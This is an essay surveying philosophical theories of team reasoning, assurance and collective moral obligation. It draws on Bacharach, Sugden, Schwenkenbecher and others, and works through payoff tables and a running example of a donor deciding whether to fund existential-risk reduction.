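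David Gauthier has long argued that rationality can require cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a later version of his theory, rational players must reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Gauthier admits he has no argument that this is a requirement of rationality and not just of what he calls "social morality".

*Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) argues that Hurley's account also fails because individuals will often do better by reasoning as individuals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player whose partner will cooperate does better by defecting than by doing her part for the team. It adds that the conditions that would make team reasoning rational for a team member also make joining the team unnecessary. Hi-Lo seems to support this, because a player who is confident that the other will choose high can choose high for purely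 individual reasons.

The point about joining being unnecessary does not apply to Shivani, the donor with $10,000. Even if she were certain that others would give the rest of the billion dollars, her gift would lower the probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 10 billion. If she discounts that probability, she has no individual reason to contribute, even if she is confident that the others will, but identifying with them could change her decision.

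Gold and Colman conclude that the obstacles to a proof probably cannot be overcome, and that anyone who thinks people ought to identify with a group will have to appeal to something other than instrumental rationality. They suggest morality, but note that this would turn team reasoning into a theory of moral choice, which many of its proponents do not intend. This change makes little difference to Shivani, because she already wants to do good and does not need a proof that rational people must be moral. She still needs to know whether morality ever requires people to think as "we".

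### Burning Building

Blomberg and Petersson discuss this using a case they call Burning Building. A fire has trapped three children, one in the first room and two in the second. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, see each other approaching from opposite sides. Agnetha can break in and Benny has a fire extinguisher, but each has time to reach only one room, and a rescue will succeed only if both go to the same one. They cannot communicate, neither faces any significant risk, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Both want to save as many children as possible, so the payoff for each is the number of children saved.

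| Burning Building | Benny: second room | Benny: first room |
|---|---|---|
| **Agnetha: second room** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agnetha: first room** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Hi-Lo game. It seems natural to tell the neighbours, "You must save the two children!", but it is unclear who has that obligation, because neither can save them both alone and together they are not an organization that could make a decision.

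One attempt to rely on individual obligations alone leads to a contradiction. Agnetha doesn't know where Benny will go, so she could give each room a probability of one half. The second room would then be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 child to her and the first 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she should go to the second. But if she knows that Benny is rational and will reason in the same way, she should expect him to go there too, which contradicts the probability of one half she started with.

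The same rule works badly in some other games. Suppose two hunters get 3 each if they hunt stag together, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hare gets 2. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either will expect 1.5 from hunting stag and so hunt hare, although both would do better if they hunted stag together.

### An obligation to reason as "we"

Schwenkenbecher thinks people can be obligated to reason as "we". In her terms, a person "we-frames" a problem when she includes what people could do together among her options, and "we-reasons" when she then works out her own part in the best option. We-framing is easier to do on purpose than identifying with a group. It also seems to demand less, because Agnetha could consider the option "we save the two children" without thinking of herself and Benny as a single agent.

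In one of Schwenkenbecher's examples, two people sit in separate rooms, each facing a red button. If both press, a person trapped under a log elsewhere will go free. If neither does, that person will probably die. Schwenkenbecher expects most people to agree that each must press the button, although neither knows what the other will do.

This rests on the view that our obligations depend on what the evidence supports, provided that we have looked into it conscientiously. People share an obligation when each has good reason to believe that a joint action is morally best, to include it among her options, and to work out her part in it. They must also be able to carry it out together without undue burden, and have no more important obligation. Someone who fails to we-frame in these circumstances makes a mistake in her moral deliberation, though she may have an excuse. Schwenkenbecher offers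 no simple rule for when to we-frame, but suggests that it should be the default for familiar joint tasks, such as helping to lift a pram onto a bus.

### A duty without a collective subject

Stephanie Collins agrees that Agnetha and Benny should each consider what they could achieve together and then do their part in the best combination of actions. But she denies that the pair has an obligation, because she thinks only agents can have duties, and a group is an agent only if its members share a procedure for making decisions. Agnetha's ability to deliberate from the pair's point of view doesn't give the pair duties. *Group Duties: Response to Critics* (Collins 2020) points out that Agnetha could also deliberate from her dog's point of view about what the dog ought to do, and the dog would still have no duties.

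Collins recommends what she calls "coalition-reasoning". A coalition is a group whose members share a goal and know that they share it. Each member should presume that the others will do their parts in the best pattern of actions, and do her own part on that basis. Members don't have to treat the group as an agent to reason this way.

Blomberg and Petersson object that Agnetha has no right to this presumption. Collins suggests that she can start by treating Benny's two choices as equally likely and become steadily more confident that he will go to the second room, but that leads back to the contradiction described above. Collins replies that Agnetha and Benny both believe, and know that they both believe, that going to the second room is best, and that relying on this belief is no more arbitrary than shifting to the group's perspective.

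The reply does not fully answer the objection. Agnetha and Benny can agree about which room is best while each still wonders whether the other will go there. A team reasoner can choose a room without settling that question first.

### A capacity without an individual duty

Blomberg and Petersson think that Agnetha and Benny do have an obligation together. A group has a collective obligation to do something, on their account, when three conditions hold:

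- Doing it would bring about the morally best outcome available.
- The members are able to do it together in their circumstances.
- Each member has the capacity, in those circumstances, to identify with the group, to reason about what they ought to do together, and to recognize this action as an option.

None of the members has a duty to use this capacity. Blomberg and Petersson compare this to promising. A person who has promised to do something needs to be able to remember it, and we can blame her if she forgets, but she need not have a separate obligation to remember.

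Blomberg and Petersson also describe two cases in which a duty to reason as "we" would be pointless. In one, Agnetha and Benny both know that each is too weak-willed to go to the second room, even after concluding that they should. In the other, both are racists who will not help the two children because of their skin colour, and each knows this about the other. On their reading of Schwenkenbecher's account, the neighbours would therefore have no collective obligation in either case. Yet it seems clear that the neighbours ought to save the two children and are to blame if they don't.

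Schwenkenbecher (2023) gives a partial answer in *Commentary for NASSP Award Symposium*, arguing that passive bystanders are not excused by the fact that each one's inaction confirms the others' belief that nobody will help. Each should have signalled her willingness to help. This argument works well for people on a railway platform, but Agnetha and Benny have no way to signal, so their case supports Blomberg and Petersson's weaker requirement.

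The drawback of that weaker requirement is that a collective obligation no longer determines what any one person should do. Blomberg and Petersson accept that each neighbour has an obligation to do their part if the other does. But if Benny is going to stay away, this requires nothing of Agnetha. If she goes to the second room anyway and he doesn't, they have failed together, although she has done nothing wrong.

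Blomberg and Petersson also deny that a person can step outside both perspectives to decide which one she ought to take. In a variation on the case, Agnetha could save one child in room A alone, Benny could save one in room B alone, or they could save three together in room C. If each cares only about how many children survive, it is best for both to go to C. But if Agnetha is going to A, Benny should go to B, because two children will then survive instead of one. Benny can therefore know which outcome is best without knowing where he should go. This casts doubt on Gold and Colman's hope that moral theory could supply a neutral standpoint.

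The conflict is sharper if morality allows each of them to care more about saving a child personally. Agnetha may then go to A as an individual, since she is certain to succeed there, but she must go to C as a member of the pair. Blomberg and Petersson think there is no final answer about which she should do.

### What each position implies for a donor

Suppose Shivani could come to think of the existential risk community as "us", but does not. These philosophers mostly have small rescues in mind, so applying their positions to her takes some extrapolation.

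Schwenkenbecher would probably tell Shivani to consider what she and the others could do together. If the evidence shows that reducing existential risk is the best of their joint options, and Shivani can work out her part, she would be wrong to dismiss that option on the grounds that her own effect is tiny. Schwenkenbecher thinks many people already reason this way when they vote or reduce their carbon footprint. The resulting obligation could still give way to other obligations, and it would exist only if enough conscientious donors reached the same conclusion.

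Reasonable disagreement can prevent a collective obligation from arising. In Schwenkenbecher's adaptation of a case from Bernard Williams, soldiers will execute twenty villagers unless two visitors, Jim and Jane, together kill one of them. If Jim and Jane reasonably disagree about whether to accept, they have no collective obligation either way. The same could be true of well-informed donors who disagree about whether AI safety is a better use of their money than bednets.

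Collins thinks much depends on whether the donors form a coalition. In the terms of her book *Group Duties* (2019), people without a shared goal or a structure for pursuing one are only a "combination", and need not reason as members of a coalition. If the donors form one, Shivani should presume that the others will do their parts and then do hers. If most people who could help will keep pursuing a comfortable life instead, she should take that into account in her plans.

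Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that people trying to benefit others as much as possible have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than the sum of what each could do alone. Shivani could therefore have a duty to tell other donors that she is willing to join them. But if her reasoning remains individual, as Blomberg and Petersson think coalition-reasoning does, presuming that the others will give does not increase her chance of making a difference. A donor who discounts could accept Collins's view of who has duties and still see no point in giving.

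Blomberg and Petersson would not say that Shivani has a duty to identify with the community. They doubt that conclusions about small rescues extend to large groups, so they might question whether the community's members together ought to reduce existential risk. Even if the members ought to, it would not follow that Shivani must think as "we" or give. As an individual who discounts, she may be permitted to buy bednets, although she would have to do her part if she took the group's perspective. Blomberg and Petersson do suggest that addressing a moral demand to people as a group can prompt them to identify with the group. Telling donors "You must solve this together" might therefore lead Shivani to see the problem as "ours", even though she had no obligation to do so beforehand.

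## Assurance that others reason the same way

Even if Shivani comes to see the existential risk community as "us", she cannot tell how many other members do. If most of them decide as individuals, the plan that would be best for everybody together may be a poor one for her to follow alone. Theories of team reasoning differ on what she must believe about the others before she does her part, and on whether she should do it even when she is almost sure nobody will join her.

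### The assurance inside simple team reasoning

A person who uses simple team reasoning is never in this position. Its premises about identification, the team objective and the best profile must all be common knowledge in S, so when they hold for one member, they hold for all. Whenever one member can conclude from the schema that she should do her part, every other member can therefore conclude the same about theirs, and each can work this out. If they are rational, they will all do their parts. As Gold and Sugden put it, each member can regard her action as her part of a collective action "that is in fact taking place".

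They imagine an open meeting to show how people could reason together in this way. Someone announces each premise, and everyone present acknowledges it as true. Someone then announces the conclusion, and everyone accepts that too, so they all leave knowing what the others think.

In standard game theory, a player of Hi-Lo can conclude only that she should choose high if the other player does. A team reasoner can conclude unconditionally that she should choose high, and the premises for that conclusion also give her assurance about the other player.

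This works only if a rational person who accepts the premises must also accept the conclusion, and Sugden does not assume that. He presents team reasoning as a "logic", a consistent set of rules that a person may endorse or decline, and takes no position on whether the rules are really valid. On this view, knowing that someone is rational doesn't tell you that she will do her part. Sugden therefore needs another answer to what Gold and Sugden call the assurance question, which is whether a team reasoner who does her part has assurance that the other members are doing theirs.

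### Working with whoever is willing

The mildest departure from ideal conditions occurs when some members of a group do not identify with it, and every member who does identify knows which others do. Bacharach calls the reasoning that suits this case restricted team reasoning. T again stands for the members of S who identify.

1. I am a member of T.
2. It is common knowledge in T that every member of T identifies with S.
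3. It is common knowledge in T that every member of T wants U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in T that one profile for the members of T makes U higher than any other, given what the rest of S will do.

Therefore, I should do my part of that profile.

Common knowledge now has to extend only to T, and the plan covers only T's members, who take everybody else's behaviour as given. They still want the best outcome for all of S, including the people who will not help them. On Bacharach's theory they cannot identify with T instead, though that might seem more natural because T's members are the people they can count on. T does not exist until individuals have identified with S.

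The best plan depends on who is willing to take part. Suppose three donors can each either put money into one large project or fund a small project of their own. The large project does 12 units of good with three contributions, 7 with two and 1 with one. Each small project does 3 units.

| Donors who choose the large project | Good from the large project | Good from small projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
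| Three | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Two | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| One | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| None | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If all three identify with the group, they should all choose the large project. If two of them know that the third will fund a small project, they should still choose the large one, since the total will be 10 rather than 9. But a donor who knows that both of the others will fund small projects should also fund a small one, because contributing to the large project alone would reduce the total from 9 to 7.

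Co-operative utilitarianism, the moral theory in Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), follows this pattern, with S as the set of all people and U as the overall good. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences. She then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves.

Regan wanted to reconcile two convictions that divide utilitarians. One is that each individual should do the best she can in her own circumstances, and the other is that any group should do the best it can together. A theory built on the first conviction permits a bad result in Hi-Lo, because when both players choose low, each is doing the best she can given the other's choice. A theory that requires everyone to do what would be best if all complied has the opposite fault, since it would require the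 lone donor to fund the large project. The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that Regan sought a theory with a property called adaptability, which means that the people who satisfy the theory, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Regan proved that no theory can have this property if it prescribes only outward acts.

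The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar. He thought that before following a practice most people ignore, one should ask whether it would do enough good if only conscientious people followed it. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed this as either circular or self-contradictory. It can look circular because, to learn whether you are willing to co-operate with me, I may need to know whether you count me as willing, and you may be asking the same about me. Regan admits that the difficulties are serious but argues that, properly understood, the idea is neither circular nor contradictory.

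Restricted reasoning also requires a lot of information. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, reports that Bacharach preferred a more general version because people often don't know for certain who will identify with a group or how everyone else will behave.

### When nobody knows who identifies

Bacharach's more general version is circumspect team reasoning. It assumes that each member of S has the same probability, ω, of identifying with S, and that members identify independently of one another. A member who identifies with S knows that she does, but she can only estimate how many others do.

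She therefore looks for a plan that doesn't require knowing who is willing. This plan, which Gold and Sugden call a protocol, gives every member of S an action to perform if that member identifies with the group. The best protocol makes U highest on average, allowing for the chance that some members will ignore it.

The premises about common knowledge also have to change, since nobody knows exactly who belongs to T. Gold and Sugden replace ordinary common knowledge with a conditional kind. A fact is common knowledge in this sense if it is true, anyone in T knows it, anyone in T knows that anyone else in T knows it, and so on. They compare T to an underground political organization divided into cells. Each member knows only a few of the others, but all of them have sworn the same oath and know that they have. A member therefore knows what every other member has sworn without knowing who they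 all are.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with individual payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0 shows how the calculation works. Let U be the average of the two payoffs, so that joint cooperation is worth 8, joint defection 6, and cooperation by one player 5. Anyone who does not identify defects. Both players identify with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². The possible protocols then have these expected values:

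- Both should defect: 6
- Only one of them, chosen in advance, should cooperate: 5ω + 6(1 − ω) = 6 − ω
- Both should cooperate: 8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 4ω² − 2ω + 6

The second protocol is always worse than the first. The third beats a guaranteed 6 only if 4ω² is greater than 2ω, so ω must be greater than one half. If a player is less likely than not to identify with the group, even people who do identify should defect, because defecting is then the better plan for the team.

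The threshold depends on what the team stands to gain and lose. G is the team's gain from joint cooperation, and L is its loss when only one member cooperates, both measured against joint defection. Joint cooperation is the best protocol when ω is greater than 2L ÷ (G + 2L). Here G is 2 and L is 1, so the threshold is one half. If joint cooperation were worth 26, G would be 20 and the threshold would fall to one eleventh.

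With these payoffs, a team benefactor, who wants what is best for the pair but reasons as an individual, would cooperate whenever she put the chance of the other's cooperating above one quarter. A team reasoner needs better odds, partly because the benefactor takes the other player's behaviour as given, so if she doesn't cooperate, she may waste the other's effort. The team reasoner is choosing a rule for both players, and can prevent this waste by having neither cooperate. Bacharach's calculation also rates the rule before anyone knows who will identify, and so counts two ways for one player to end up cooperating alone. A player who counted only the cases in which she herself identifies would compare 5 + 3ω with 6, and would need ω to exceed only one third.

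Bacharach used the theory to explain why some people cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, seeing a problem "for us", while others see a problem "for me" and defect. This explanation doesn't fit every set of payoffs. With a threshold of one half, the theory predicts that either more than half of players will cooperate or none will, but the usual rate in experiments is between 40 and 50 per cent. The theory can produce a rate of 40 per cent only if the threshold is below 40 per cent, which requires L to be less than a third of G, or if players overestimate how many others identify with the group.

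The theory also needs an account of how a player knows ω. Bacharach suggested that a person who comes to see a situation as a problem "for us" gets some sense of how likely others are to see it the same way. In a footnote that Gold quotes, he noted a simplification, since a person might identify with the group without going on to reason as a member of it. Strictly, ω is the probability of identifying multiplied by the probability of then reasoning as a team. If 60 per cent of people identify and 80 per cent of those reason as a team, ω is 0.48, just under the threshold.

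### When a lone contribution still helps

In the games discussed so far, a player who cooperates alone makes the pair worse off. Gold and Sugden also consider games in which she makes the pair better off. They give no numbers for this case, but individual payoffs of 14, 8, 2 and 0 fit their description.

| A lone contribution helps | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 8, 8 (average 8) | 0, 14 (average 7) |
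| **Player 1: defect** | 14, 0 (average 7) | 2, 2 (average 2) |

This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better for herself by defecting, whatever the other does, and both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. But one player's cooperation now raises the average from 2 to 7 even if the other defects. If both are to cooperate whenever they identify, the expected value is

8ω² + 14ω(1 − ω) + 2(1 − ω)² = −4ω² + 10ω + 2

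This is more than 2 for every positive ω. It is also more than 2 + 5ω, the value of asking only one player to cooperate, so there is no threshold for ω to reach.

| Probability of identifying (ω) | First game: both cooperate | First game: both defect | Second game: both cooperate | Second game: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.84 | 6 | 2.96 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5.75 | 6 | 4.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
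| 0.75 | 6.75 | 6 | 7.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

A player in the second game might identify with the pair but think there is only a one in a hundred chance that the other player does. Under circumspect reasoning, she should cooperate, even though she will almost certainly get nothing while the other player gets 14. Under restricted reasoning, she should cooperate even if she is certain that the other player will defect. In both versions, a team reasoner has assurance only about the other members of T, and in this game she may be the only member.

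### Sugden's condition

Sugden thinks that a team reasoner should not act in these circumstances. His version, mutually assured team reasoning, makes assurance a premise:

1. I belong to S.
2. I identify with S, and I acknowledge that its objective is U.
3. The members of S have reciprocal reason to believe that each of them identifies with S and acknowledges that its objective is U.
4. The members of S have reciprocal reason to believe that each of them endorses this form of reasoning and acts on it.
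5. The members of S have common reason to believe that one profile, A, makes U higher than any other does.

Therefore, I should do my part of A.

A person has reason to believe something, in Sugden's sense, if she can infer it from things she accepts as true by rules of inference she accepts as valid. A group has common reason to believe something if each member has reason to believe it, has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it, and so on, as with common knowledge.

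Reciprocal reason to believe includes only what each person has reason to believe about the other, not about herself. Suppose two people have played the Prisoner's Dilemma many times, have always cooperated, and are about to play again in the same conditions. Player 1 can infer from experience that Player 2 will cooperate, that he expects her to cooperate, and that he knows she expects him to cooperate. But she cannot start from the premise that she herself will cooperate, because that is what she is trying to decide. Common reason to believe that both will cooperate would include this premise.

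The fourth premise refers to the form of reasoning it belongs to, so Sugden's version seems open to the objection that Harrison made to Harrod: if each of us will act only if the other will, it is hard to see how either of us can start. Gold and Sugden answer with the example of an international treaty that comes into effect once a certain number of states have ratified it. A state binds itself when it ratifies the treaty, but it need not do anything until enough others have ratified too. Nobody finds such treaties paradoxical. Someone who endorses mutually assured team reasoning likewise makes a commitment by herself, but she is to act on it only when she has assurance that the others have made it too. For that she needs reason to think that they already endorse the same rule and live by it, and she doesn't have to find out first what they will decide on this occasion.

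The treaty is more convenient than the reasoning because governments can count ratifications, whereas nobody can directly observe which rules of reasoning other people endorse. A treaty can also take effect without every state, but premises 3 and 4 concern every member of S. If one member plainly doesn't identify with the group, the others cannot use the schema unless they redraw the group to exclude her, which is easy enough in a group of three but much harder with thousands of donors.

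On this theory, assurance is not sufficient for action either. Gold points out that a person could be confident that everyone else will do their part and still decline to endorse team reasoning. A person could also endorse team reasoning but never act on it because she never gets the assurance.

### Reciprocity or the best result

The second game divides the two theorists. Bacharach's reasoner contributes although she is almost sure to be alone, and Sugden's does not.

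Sugden's case rests on his view that team reasoning should explain how people cooperate to their mutual advantage, each doing her part on the understanding that the others will do theirs. The lone contributor has no such understanding with anybody. She gets 0 when she could have had 2, and the other player gets 14 by taking advantage of her. Since Sugden thinks a team's objective should serve every member's advantage, he would also object to measuring its success by an average, which doesn't reflect how the players share the gains. On a measure he could accept, 0 and 14 might not count as better for the team than 2 and 2.

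Bacharach can reply that the player already identifies with the pair and wants U to be as high as possible. The other player belongs to the pair, so his 14 counts toward its success even though he did nothing to deserve it. U will be at least 7 if she cooperates and almost certainly 2 if she defects. Defecting would not teach him anything, since they play once and anonymously. If she defected because he might not reciprocate, she would let the pair do badly for a reason unrelated to its objective. Bacharach claims only that cooperating is rational for someone who identifies with the pair and wants U to be as high as possible, not that she ought to identify with it.

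According to Gold, these positions also treat uncertainty differently. Bacharach's reasoners maximize the expected value of the team's objective, and a small chance that others will join in is just a low value of ω. Sugden's reasoners don't maximize anything under uncertainty, and they don't reason as a team unless they are sure that everyone will cooperate. In the first game, with ω at 0.9, joint cooperation has an expected value of 7.44 compared with 6 for joint defection, so Bacharach's reasoner cooperates despite a one in ten chance that the other player will exploit her. Sugden's theory has no numerical threshold for deciding whether a nine in ten chance of cooperation is enough.

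Bacharach once explored a position between the two. Jurgis Karpus and Gold describe his early model from 1997, in which some people can see a problem from both the individual's and the group's perspective. These people choose the cooperative option if it is best for the team and no worse for them than any solution that individual reasoning offers, which protects them in much the way Sugden wants.

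Each argument holds for a different kind of team. People who share housework want a fair exchange, so someone who does all of it has a complaint even if the house is clean. People trying to rescue a child want the child to live, so a rescuer loses nothing she cares about when a bystander fails to help.

The rescuer example also shows that Sugden's demands for mutual advantage and assurance are separate. If both players care only about the average payoff, a lone contributor is not worse off by her own standards, so she meets his condition of mutual advantage. She still lacks assurance, so she cannot draw a conclusion from his schema, but she may not need to. A team benefactor should cooperate in the second game whatever she expects, since 8 is more than 7 and 7 is more than 2. Team reasoning makes a practical difference to her only if something stops her from acting on the good she can do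 alone, as when a donor discounts a tiny chance of success.

### Where assurance can come from

People can create assurance by committing themselves in public, as in Gilbert's theory, provided they can trust each other to keep their word. Donors might do this by making a public pledge.

Experience is another source of assurance. Gold and Sugden mention the practice of giving directions to strangers who ask. Nobody has promised to do this, but someone who has seen it happen many times may take it as evidence that others identify with the group and endorse team reasoning. The evidence is indirect, since people might give directions out of habit or kindness, so it may not show that the same people would cooperate on a new and more demanding task.

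Good evidence about how people usually behave can still leave room for exceptions. In *Sugden's team preferences* (2020), Schönhuber imagines students who share an escalator, with those in a hurry on the left and those walking slowly on the right. Ann knows the arrangement, believes that everyone follows it and thinks of herself as part of the group, but she still stands on the left when she wants to chat with her friend John. Schönhuber concludes that the 2000 version of Sugden's theory does not deal adequately with self-interest. The later schema partly answers this objection, because its fourth premise requires reason to believe that members act on team reasoning as well as endorse it. But this requirement makes assurance harder to get, since knowing that Ann identifies with the group is no longer enough.

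Bacharach relies on knowledge of how people frame a situation, which can be strong in simple cases. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two Hi-Lo games, with high-to-low payoff ratios of 10 to 1 and 10 to 9. In each game, 54 students chose high. Anyone who shares the students' sense that the choice is obvious has good grounds for expecting others to share it. The Prisoner's Dilemma offers much weaker grounds, because people can see it in two ways.

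Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, raises a difficulty for any theory that bases assurance on evidence. Roth argues that if team reasoning is to be fundamentally distinct from individual reasoning, a team reasoner's belief that the others reason as a team must be rational without resting on evidence in the usual way. In Hi-Lo, for example, if Player 1 has evidence that Player 2 will choose high, she can choose high as an individual without thinking about what "we" should do. The objection is weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where evidence that the other player will cooperate gives an individual reasoner no reason to cooperate. Someone who cooperates in response to that evidence must be reasoning in some other way or pursuing some other goal.

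In *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations*, Guala, Mittone and Ploner (2013) had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two possible actions and varied what they believed about each other. Belonging to the same group consistently increased cooperation only when the players had common knowledge of it. This fits Sugden's view that people hold back without assurance. Bacharach's theory can also explain it, if common knowledge of membership raises the players' estimate of ω above the threshold. An experiment could distinguish the theories only if a lone contribution helped the group and the players were confident that nobody else would contribute.

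## How size and anonymity affect the two conditions

Blomberg and Petersson list the features of Burning Building that put the neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, in an unusually good position to reason as a team. The two know that together they can achieve something important that neither can achieve alone. Each can identify the other, and no other emergency competes for their attention. The whole situation is common knowledge, and once they have chosen a room, each knows what to do.

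Large problems often lack all of these features. Citizens might together be able to overthrow a dictator, and the world's affluent people might together slow global warming, but nobody in either group is in Agnetha and Benny's position. Many philosophers assume that if an account of collective obligation works for small rescues, it will work for these cases too. Blomberg and Petersson are "somewhat sceptical" and leave the question open. They do not link the missing features to identification and assurance, but the theories of Bacharach, Sugden and Gilbert suggest how the absence of each feature would matter.

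| Feature that large groups lose | Effect on identification | Effect on assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Each contribution is necessary | People no longer see that they depend on one another | Helps or harms, depending on how many contributors the task needs |
| Members can pick one another out | Unclear who "we" are | Members cannot watch one another or exchange promises |
| No rival emergency competes | Several groups compete to be "we" | Others may be doing their part for a different group |
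| The situation is common knowledge | Little direct effect | Members cannot tell what others know or expect |
| Each person's part is obvious | Little direct effect | Even willing members may do the wrong thing |

These losses depend on more than group size. People in a full stadium can have common knowledge that a fire has started, while five strangers who each read about a problem at home may lack common knowledge of it.

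### When no single contribution is necessary

Schwenkenbecher distinguishes tasks that need every available helper, which she calls strict joint necessity, from tasks with more helpers than needed, which she calls wide joint necessity. Two hikers face strict joint necessity if they can free a third only by lifting a fallen tree together. Her example of wide joint necessity is a 2014 rescue in Perth, Western Australia, in which dozens of commuters pushed a train to tilt it away from a trapped man.

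A commuter who asks "What should I do?" has to guess how many others will push. Her effort makes a difference only if the others are exactly one person short. If more of them push, her help isn't needed, and if fewer do, it isn't enough.

To see how unlikely that can be, suppose that 30 people are on the platform, it takes 12 to move the train, and each person has an independent 60 per cent chance of pushing. The probability that exactly 11 of the other 29 push is just under 1 per cent, but the probability that the train moves is about 99 per cent. A commuter who ignored probabilities below 1 per cent would see no point in helping, and if everyone reasoned that way, the man would die.

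With the same 60 per cent chance each, Agnetha and Benny would both go to the second room only 36 per cent of the time. The larger group is more reliable because it can succeed without some of its members. But if the train needed 24 people, the chance of moving it would fall below 2 per cent. So a member of a large group can sometimes have good assurance of success without knowing what any particular person will do, if she has a good estimate of ω, the probability that a given member identifies with the group. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. On a real platform they watch one another, and early hesitation could hold everybody back.

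People may identify less with the group even when success is likely. Bacharach thought that people tend to think as "we" when they see that they need one another, and a commuter who sees twenty people already pushing may not feel needed. If helping is burdensome, the best plan may excuse some members from helping, with nothing to determine which ones.

### Contributions to a shared goal

Schwenkenbecher agrees that small rescues are a poor model for large problems. In *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations*, she criticizes Garrett Cullity for comparing aid to the global poor with two people working a winch to save someone from drowning. Bystanders in such cases can see the solution, talk to each other and finish quickly with little sacrifice, which people trying to end global poverty mostly can't do.

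In 2013, Schwenkenbecher opposed the view that large groups can have collective obligations. Her book *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) offers a "qualified defence" of that view, which relies on a distinction between two kinds of collective action. Cooperative joint action, such as dancing a tango, requires people to keep adjusting to each other. Distributive action consists of separate contributions that people make towards a shared goal, as when neighbours take turns clearing rubbish from a beach. Reforming unfair trade agreements takes cooperative action, ideally by institutions, but a large and scattered public can pay for disaster relief through distributive action.

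Distributive action requires much less knowledge. According to Schwenkenbecher, a contributor often needs only to know the plan and to believe that some other people probably share her intention. Some tasks require public knowledge, which exists when most members know something and most of them know that most members know it. Charities can spread it through their campaigns. Public knowledge is much weaker than the common knowledge in simple team reasoning, but it could help a circumspect team reasoner estimate ω. Believing that "some" others will contribute would not be enough when a task needs many people.

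Felix Pinkert argues that the world's affluent people have no joint duty to remedy global poverty because they would take too long to become able to act together. Schwenkenbecher replies that poverty is a cluster of problems that create different obligations, and that existing charities already offer people a pattern of action to join.

Schwenkenbecher concedes that such obligations are only weakly collective. What the group could achieve determines what each person should do, but members need not answer to one another. A strongly collective obligation might also require them to coordinate, spread information and make up for people who fail to contribute, and scattered groups may be unable to create those ties. This brings her closer to Blomberg and Petersson. Contributing to a shared goal does not require identification, but she expects it to strengthen as members learn more about what the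 others know and do. If so, improving assurance could also strengthen identification.

### Contributors who do not share the aim

Many people contribute to large projects without caring whether the projects succeed. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) imagines that Abel pays Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to work on his house. Baker scrapes off the old paint and Charlie applies the new. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is quitting, and Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will be paid anyway. Shapiro says that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, the two have intentionally painted the house together, although neither ever intended that they paint it. A programmer at a large software company may be just as indifferent to the product's success.

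Shapiro uses the example against Bratman's theory, on which each participant intends that the group act. Bratman explains how two people can both have this intention by saying that each expects the other's intention to depend on his own. This explanation is plausible for two house painters. It is less plausible for three friends planning a party that any two of them could hold, and it fails for thousands of employees who don't know who most of the others are. Team reasoning avoids this difficulty because the reasoner concludes only that she should do her own part.

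Shapiro proposes that people can act together through a shared plan. Someone must have designed the plan at least partly for them, and each must accept it, which means doing her own part and letting the others do theirs. They need not know the whole plan, but they must be able to find out the parts that concern them. Shapiro also requires common knowledge that the plan exists and that people are following it, though Schwenkenbecher thinks public knowledge would be enough. She reads Shapiro's theory as an account of distributive action, but Baker doesn't fit that description well because he doesn't intend his scraping to serve a shared goal.

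In Gold and Sugden's terms, Baker belongs to S, the whole group, but not to T, the members who identify with it. A workmate who does identify with the group can still rely on him to scrape as long as Abel pays. Restricted team reasoning allows for members like Baker, but Sugden's version does not. Paid workers can therefore make a plan more reliable without providing the kind of assurance Sugden has in mind.

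But Baker will do only what Abel has specified. When Charlie threatens to leave, Baker neither tries to persuade him to stay nor picks up a brush himself. Shapiro thinks large ventures rarely succeed without some central authority to organize people and settle their conflicts. A group without an authority or wages would depend more on members who care about the whole result.

### Telling identification apart from expectation

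Experiments have often shown that people cooperate more with members of their own group, but this does not prove that they reason as a team. Gold points out that people who identify with a group also tend to like its members more and expect more cooperation from them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, greater altruism or higher expectations could produce the same behaviour as team reasoning, and it is unclear how to measure which is responsible.

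Guala and colleagues found that shared membership reliably raises cooperation only when it is common knowledge, which helps to separate these effects. If membership only made a player care more about her partner, she should cooperate more even when her partner didn't know they shared a group. But when only one of them knew, the effect was inconsistent. This suggests that players' expectations of each other matter, though it doesn't show whether common knowledge also strengthened identification. The researchers also tried three ways of creating groups on a trivial basis, and one produced no group identity. For people scattered around the world, these results suggest that a label each person holds privately may do little to raise cooperation.

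Gold thinks coordination games provide a cleaner test. The players receive equal payoffs in every outcome, so caring about the other player does not change what either wants, and neither can gain by letting the other down. But almost everyone succeeds in Hi-Lo, which leaves little room for identification to improve the result. Experimenters have therefore made coordination harder by giving the worse option an eye-catching label, adding options or making the payoffs unequal.

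Experiments on team reasoning usually compare it with cognitive hierarchy theory, in which each player assumes that the others think less deeply than she does. The simplest players choose at random or pick whatever stands out. Players at the next level choose the best response to them, and so on. Gold describes the results of four such experiments as mixed and hard to explain with a single theory.

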